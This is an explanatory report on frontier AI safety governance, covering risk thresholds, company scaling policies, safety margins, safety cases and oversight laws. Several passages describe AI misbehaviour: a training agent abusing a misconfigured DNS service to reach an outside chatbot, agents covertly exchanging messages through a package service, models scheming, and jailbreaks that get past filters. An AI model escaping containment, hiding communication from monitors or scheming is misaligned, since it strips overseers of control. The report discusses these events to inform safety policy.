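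Mengesha gives another reason to invest in resilience. Even prevention that worked 99% of the time would sometimes fail, and AI companies' safety policies focus much more on preventing failures than on what different organisations should do after one. Companies have little incentive to fill this gap, because they would bear the costs while everyone benefited.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, partly to limit capture.

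Other fields have precedents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within set times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that people in different countries can quickly understand how serious one is. AI incidents are harder to classify. If a model copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing else, for instance, it would be unclear who should respond. Health and nuclear agencies also developed their systems over decades, often by learning from accidents, and Mengesha doubts that there will be as much time with AI.

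Resilience could limit the deaths from an engineered pandemic or stop a cyberattack from spreading, and it might keep a small loss of control from becoming a large one. It would do much less against highly capable AI systems, and nothing after extinction. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk. Prevention can still be worthwhile when resilience reduces the harm. In the example, halving the harm raises the chance of hazard at which delay breaks even from 0.1% to only 0.2%, so a company that thought the chance was 1% should still wait.

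## Risk thresholds, safety margins and if-then commitments

A company or government that accepts the case for prevention still has to decide when to act. If it waits to decide until a model is finished, the people deciding will have a product ready to sell and rivals close behind. The usual remedy is to agree beforehand on a threshold and what must happen when a model crosses it.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

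A risk threshold is the highest level of expected or probable harm that people treat as acceptable. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of AI raising the chance of a biological catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers predefined safeguards or a halt. An early Anthropic threshold covered models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. A model reached this threshold if it passed at least half of a set of test tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten.

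American and European aviation regulators set a risk threshold for airliners. Any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Officials derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or about one every ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate by 100.

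Manufacturers can work with this limit because they know how often pumps and sensors break. They have no such figures for software, because nobody can say how often a program will fail in untested situations. Aviation regulators therefore require stricter development and checking for programs whose failure could bring down the aircraft, instead of asking for a software failure rate.

AI companies have a similar problem and have settled on a similar solution. Suppose a government adopted the 0.01-point limit for each year. If ten people a year seriously tried to start a pandemic, the limit would allow a model to add at most about one in 100,000 to each person's chance of success. If a thousand people tried, it would allow only one in ten million. Nobody knows how many people will try, or how to convert a score on a virology test into a chance of success, but a company can measure the score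 itself.

The drawback is that the score doesn't show how much risk remains. IAPS makes this criticism of Anthropic's 50% rule, which is hard to translate into a risk to society. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations in other industries normally decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate the risk, and then reduce it to that level. A company that starts with capability thresholds has either skipped the first step or taken it without disclosing it.

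### From a test to a safeguard

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a named safeguard takes effect if testers find a named capability. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

In biology, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then tighten its security and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process on its own. At that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

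OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations, and chooses in advance what score on each would be a warning sign. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best settings and tools available, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. The results go to a group of OpenAI leaders, who either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests. If they decide it has, they review a second report on the safeguards and make a recommendation. Senior management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process at that level.

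The group considers how good the tests were as well as the score, so a high score does not trigger anything by itself. This is sensible when a test is flawed, but it leaves more room for argument than the rules proposed in the 2024 *Science* article, which would tighten automatically.

Companies also set very different thresholds. The differences are clearest for AI that speeds up AI research, where the main thresholds are as follows.

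| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, and a delay in some circumstances |
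| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Progress substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If a year of normal progress multiplied the effective scale of models by 9, a year at Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate would multiply it by 81, and a year at OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal rate would multiply it by about 59,000. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is just below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's.

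On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only a single model.

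### How the promises have changed

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place.

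Anthropic adjusted this policy twice in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research into two. The lower one covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In May, it loosened its security standard by widening the group of insiders its defences did not have to stop, such as employees working for a foreign state.

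The third version, from February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For highly capable AI, the industry recommendations call for a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

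As the release-or-delay example showed, this reasoning holds only when rivals are very likely to go ahead. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry in some cases where it is confident that other developers are doing so. Neither promise applies if Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals will do, so uncertainty favours going ahead, which is the opposite of what the precautionary principle recommends.

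The current policy also has no threshold for automating entry-level research. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible. Without them, a company can get close to its most serious threshold before any rule about AI research takes effect.

In other respects the policy is stricter. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, including whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report that covers a model past the AI-research threshold, and can publish disagreements. Anthropic also sets public goals and grades itself on them. One was to build an internal method for getting past its biological-weapons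 filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is narrower than Anthropic's exception because it depends on what a rival has done rather than what one might do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar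 ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally.

OpenAI tightened its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring is now compulsory when OpenAI trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The system checks every token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing power required.

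In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The 2025 framework had left the safeguards for this level to be decided later. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and then released Astra with stronger safeguards. A company loses much of the benefit of committing in advance if it decides what a threshold requires only when a model is about to cross it.

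A company can change any of these promises, which weakens them all. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes the differences each time. But a company can also revise a threshold because it is about to become inconvenient, and outsiders will often struggle to tell why a threshold was revised. There are also doubts about who applies the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

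### Safety margins

A test score shows what testers got one version of a model to do, but people may later get it to do more. A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a measured level and a threshold to allow for error and change.

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what models can do, and must leave a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything it can do, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. It must also be appropriate to the risk, but the Code gives no figure.

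Suppose a company decides that a model needs strong safeguards if it can complete 50% of a set of dangerous laboratory-planning tasks. Its testers think better prompting could add 10 percentage points to the score they measure. They also expect further training and better tools to add another 10 before the next test. The safeguards should therefore take effect at a measured score of 50 − 10 − 10 = 30%. A model that scores 35% would trigger them, because a skilled user might be able to raise its score to 55% by the next test.

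The company should add the two allowances together because better prompting and further training both push the score up. The usual formula for combining allowances, √(10² + 10²), gives about 14 points, but it assumes independent errors that are equally likely to go either way and so partly cancel out. Using it here would set the trigger at about 36%, and the model that scored 35% would need no extra safeguards.

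Chance can raise or lower a score. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 30% will score 25% or less about one time in six. The company can allow for this by lowering the trigger further or using more tasks.

The right margin also depends on how fast models are improving. If they improved twice as fast, the allowance for progress would grow from 10 points to 20 and the trigger would fall to 20%, unless the company tested twice as often. Google DeepMind covers the gap between tests with an alert threshold, a score at which a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round.

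Safeguards need their own safety margin, because changing the trigger does not help if they fail. Suppose the company will accept at most 10 useful answers for every 10,000 dangerous requests, and its filter lets 5 through in testing. If attackers find a way to make the filter fail four times as often, 20 will get through. To stay within the limit even then, the filter can let through no more than 2.5 per 10,000 in testing.

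Companies have mostly used a less precise margin, acting when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before adding protections, it would have been working with a Critical model under weaker rules until then.

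Anthropic's threshold for AI research allows for some change because it covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. The threshold needs this allowance because METR's margin of error includes rates above and below it.

A wide margin also triggers safeguards for some models that would never have become dangerous, and monitoring that takes 20% more computing power is expensive. When a safeguard takes little money or effort, such as keeping better records, a company can trigger it far earlier than necessary without much harm. A trigger that halts development needs a narrower margin or better tests, because a false alarm does much more damage.

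### Who should decide what is acceptable

Whoever sets risk thresholds decides how much risk other people must live with. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harm or set risk thresholds. The committee concludes that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately make these decisions, with advice from research institutions. Another gap is the lack of any legal power to test models before release.

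Britain already has risk thresholds for industrial accidents that specify both severity and probability. In 2001 its Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a hazardous site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeded one in 5,000 per year.

The draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress uses a similar number of casualties but sets no probability. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, which draws on a copy that Politico obtained in October 2026, the government could block only models that could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal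 judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model. No other agency could suspend it.

TechSpot mocks the thresholds for excluding a disaster that causes $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. Any cut-off excludes cases just below it, and other laws would still apply to smaller disasters. OpenAI uses much higher thresholds for its own decisions, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

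The bill's failure to specify a probability is a bigger problem. If "could" covers any possibility, however remote, almost every capable model qualifies, and the bill has the same defect as Manson's "catastrophe principle". If it means that harm is likely, the government might never win a case about an unprecedented danger. A judge would have to choose a standard in between, and so set the risk threshold that Congress had left out. The bill could also miss harm that builds up gradually. If a model contributed to 100 separate attacks that each killed ten people, 1,000 people would die, but no single attack would reach the bill's threshold for harm. California's law on frontier AI, whose wording the bill resembles, counts only harm from a single incident.

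An AI company also has an obvious conflict of interest when it drafts the rule for blocking AI models. Anthropic has at least asked for someone else to have the power to block them. Constantin (2026) covered the policy framework behind the bill in June, in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

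Other proposals would give governments a larger role. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American plan, would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, within six months. The plan models these levels on the US Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls on governments to set safety standards and consider whether some capabilities should be off-limits.

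The best argument for letting companies set thresholds is that they know their models and can react quickly, whereas a law that named a particular test score would soon be out of date. But that argument applies mainly to capability thresholds. How large a chance of mass death people will accept is not a technical question, and the answer does not change with every new model. A legislature could set that limit and leave a regulator to turn it into test scores, with margins, and revise them as tests improve. The regulator's estimates would be far rougher than those in aviation, but companies already make the same estimates implicitly whenever they choose a capability threshold, and an official figure would let others challenge those estimates.

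## Safety cases and the burden of proof

Once a threshold is set, someone has to determine whether a model crosses it, and regulators need a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof is the duty to show that a system is safe, or that it is dangerous, and whoever bears it loses the decision if they fail to meet it. For new medicines, the manufacturer bears the burden. Under the draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to Congress, the government would bear it, because officials would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

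### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous system or by blocking a safe one. Better evidence makes both errors less likely, but when the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator can avoid one only by risking the other.

Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Tests expose 4 of the dangerous models and clear 600 of the safe ones. The results for the other 396 are inconclusive, so whether the regulator approves them depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

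| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show danger | 6 | 0 |
| The developer must show safety | 0 | 390 |

Putting the burden on developers causes many more mistakes, but each does much less harm. In the release-or-delay example, releasing a hazardous system instead of delaying it loses 9,980 units, and delaying a safe one loses 10. The 6 hazardous releases expected when the regulator bears the burden would therefore lose about 59,900 units, compared with 3,900 for the 390 delays expected when developers bear it. Blocking the safe models permanently would lose each model's full 100 units, or 39,000 in total, which is still less than the loss from the hazardous releases. But if only one of the 396 models were dangerous, blocking them all permanently would lose about four times as much as approving them all.

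The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If the regulator must show danger, a developer has little to gain from a test that might reveal it. If the developer must show safety, inconclusive results keep its product off the market, so it has a reason to pay for better tests, but also to choose tests that its model will pass.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. The proposal does not specify where the limits lie or how a developer would pass the check, so it does not settle how much proof is enough.

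British safety regulators use a standard called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that this standard could help with AI, where even a negligible chance of extinction seems to imply an infinite expected harm. It is hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to reducing an infinite harm. ALARP would work here only if regulators treated extinction as a very large but finite loss.

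### Building a safety case

Developers who bear the burden of proof need a way to set out their evidence. Several industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings now use them too.

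Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot does not give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. The company has to make this top claim precise. It might define a novice as someone with no laboratory training, and meaningful help as anything that raises a novice's chance of success by more than a set amount compared with using the internet alone.

The company then describes the setting, in which people can reach the model only through the company's servers and filters check every request and answer. The case expires when the company releases a new version. The company would also need a new case if it later published the model's weights or let customers retrain the model.

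Next, the company breaks the top claim into smaller claims that it can test. A novice could get help by asking openly, by getting around the filters before anyone notices, or by obtaining a copy of the model without filters. If the company shows that all these routes are closed and that there are no others, the top claim follows. For each smaller claim, the company lists the supporting evidence and the doubts that would defeat the claim if they proved correct.

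| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop almost all open requests | Refusal rates on a large set of dangerous questions | Real users split a question into parts that look harmless |
| Getting round the filters takes more skill or time than a novice has | The efforts of experts whom the company paid to try | Somebody publishes a method that anyone can copy |
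| Staff close suspicious accounts before a user has learned enough | Drills with staged attackers | A user spreads the requests over many accounts |
| Nobody outside can get the unfiltered model | Security audits | An employee steals a copy |

The company must also explain why the evidence is good enough. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI safety cases because it backs the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

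Refusal rates show why the argument in a safety case matters. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, a user who made 50 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A single answer might be useless to a novice, who needs help with many steps. But the requests may not be independent. A universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any forbidden request, could get the user all the answers at once. An average refusal rate is very weak evidence of how hard such a trick is to find.

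The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak for each model by random search. Some defences held up well, while others failed quickly and cheaply, depending on the company and the type of danger. A terrorist whom one model refuses could therefore try another, so even a sound safety case for one model does not show that the public is safe from all of them.

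### Inability, safeguards and trust

The case above depends on safeguards, so *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) would call it a control argument. A developer can instead argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that it could but can be trusted not to. The paper also describes a more speculative option, in which people rely on the judgment of other AI systems they have found credible.

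Inability is the simplest argument. If the model does badly at laboratory planning even when it never refuses, and novices who use it do no better than novices with only the internet, the company does not need filters. This is also the best argument for an open-weight model, because users can try to remove its safeguards.

The inability argument weakens as models improve. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to rely on it, and expected it to fail once models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. This happened quickly in biology, where the developers that added extra safeguards in 2025 could no longer make the argument with confidence.

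The evidence for inability is also indirect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) acknowledges that it had to use benchmark scores as a proxy for real help without comprehensive studies of human users. A high score does not prove that a novice would succeed, and a low score might only mean that the benchmark left out the kind of help a novice needs.

Control arguments can fail for a similar reason. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers a model that might manipulate people to pursue its own goals. Testers estimate the worst it could do by playing the attacker themselves, but this becomes unreliable once the model is about as skilled as they are. The problem is less severe in the bioweapon case because the filters have to stop a novice, who does not get better at evading them as the model becomes more capable. This no longer holds if the novice can get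 another AI system to plan the attack on the filters.

To argue from trust, the company would have to show that the model reliably refuses to help with a weapon, however cleverly someone disguises the request. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers do not want). The training reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but a developer that relied on trust alone would still have to justify accepting the scheming that remained. Buhl and colleagues point out that there are no well-established methods for supporting arguments from trust, and that the stakes will be higher by the time developers need them.

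### Safety cases in practice

Much of the published work on AI safety cases consists of sketches and templates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research priority in 2024. Its researchers have helped write a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, a sketch of a control argument, and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has published sketches of parts of a safety case for more dangerous models.

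Companies have also put the idea into their policies. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's promise to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic's current policy requires regular risk reports. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

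On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes several layers of safeguards. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

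OpenAI relies on different arguments at each stage. During research it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. When staff start to use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Containment then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, together with filters and monitoring. Trust, the argument with the least established methods, therefore becomes more important as the model gets more access.

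An incident on 20 September had already tested the claim about containment. An agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot, so training was not fully cut off from the internet. The monitoring worked better, detecting the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

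### A method from older industries

Engineers developed safety cases for systems such as reactors and aircraft, which they understand much better than anyone understands a frontier model. They also have detailed standards to work from, such as the international standard for vehicle electronics, while AI developers have no comparable standard. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods from older industries may not work for AI.

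They still think the approach can transfer if AI companies adopt all of it. They mainly object that work on AI safety cases usually begins when the model is finished. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. A company that only tests a finished model can show only that it found no problem.

In this version of the bioweapon argument, the training data is too large for the developer to remove every dangerous passage, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is also imperfect, so the developer teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer then records the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the complaint because they apply before and during training.

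### Hazards nobody listed

A safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for managing software packages. They also reached the internet through that service. An engineer could have written a careful case for the containment without considering that agents might use a package service to exchange messages.

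The best remedy is to look for evidence against the case. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models try to break out of its containment, and they may find routes that people would miss. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), OpenAI's September guidelines also require a colleague from outside the training team to write a dissent report that describes any holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. If anyone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected training run.

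Clymer and colleagues similarly recommended in 2024 that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history does not show that reading both would be a mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the developer's argument has to think of every objection alone.

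### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, thinks safety cases can make people overconfident. She advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the solution, and ended up writing a paper against using them in American regulation. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) blames confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. She thought most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

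The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. According to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss and described a "culture of paper safety", in which people produced documents at the expense of real safety.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway, and regulators are more likely to demand safety cases from dangerous industries. It would be better to compare similar oil platforms with and without safety cases.

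Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied to the critics in 2020. They accepted that confirmation bias is a real risk but rejected the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, finds that AI developers largely do leave them until the end. The reply is therefore weaker for AI than for the industries it was written about.

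AI companies also have a financial interest in the conclusion of a safety case. At OpenAI, management can reject the safety advisers' recommendations. The September guidelines let each senior leader who reviews a safety case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, veto a training run. This helps if one of them is worried, but they all work for a company that wants to have the model.

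Independent review is therefore essential. An engineer summarising the debate in another message on the same mailing list suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors may publish, but it is still voluntary, and assessors who depend on a company for access have a reason not to antagonise it.

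Liability for false claims would give companies another reason to be honest. A written safety case makes it easier to prove that a company made a false claim, because it records what the company said and what evidence it had at the time. But the threat of a lawsuit mainly deters people who know they are misleading others, and confirmation bias leads people to believe their own bad arguments.

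## Mandatory oversight: access, testing, incident reports and liability

In November 2026, four outside organisations began evaluating OpenAI's safeguards from inside the company, at its invitation. OpenAI could end the arrangement, and rival developers did not have to adopt a similar one. Mandatory oversight would give public bodies, or evaluators they approve, a legal right to see and check what developers are doing.

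Amodei wants oversight to be compulsory, although Anthropic has also invited evaluators in. He reasons that one company's defection could put the public at risk even if the others behave safely, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most demanding law in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries systemic risk, meaning roughly that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

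California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of annual revenue, while the EU could fine the same company $600 million.

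SB 53 is based on the "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies know most about their models, so they design their own safety practices, and the state checks whether they do what they said. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes this approach as a way to collect evidence for later policies. Its weakness is that a vague safety framework commits a company to little. These frameworks began as voluntary promises after the Seoul summit, but new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements, which is why Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined those of 12 companies.

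Illinois and New York have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

No federal law requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* notes. A June 2026 executive order lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute who supports the order but worries about how much discretion it gives the director of the National Security Agency. The government could use the reviews against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic.

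The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the Trump administration regularly prevents AI releases based on unspecified criteria. If that is right, American companies already need something close to government permission to release AI, but nobody outside the government knows the criteria.

Congress has produced many drafts but has not passed a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The most ambitious draft of the year was the Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year but suspend state laws on AI development for three years, probably including SB 53.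 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto it.

### Registration and outside testing

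Regulators can only check models they know about, so some governments have required developers to report large training runs. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, so officials can find out about a model before its training ends. The United States had a similar requirement, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, under President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

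Registration misses more models as training methods improve. These methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year, according to the 2024 *Science* article. If that rate continues, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold.

Officials also learn from registration only that a model exists. To learn what it can do, they have to rely on the company's tests or arrange their own. In 2024, British MPs were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the government's new AI institute test their models before release, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. The institute still has no legal right of access.

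A right to test may achieve little if the tester lacks time or power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found both problems in a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five companies each release a new model every two months, and each test occupies one team for a month. Two teams could test 24 of the 30 models released each year, and the other six would reach the public without a completed test.

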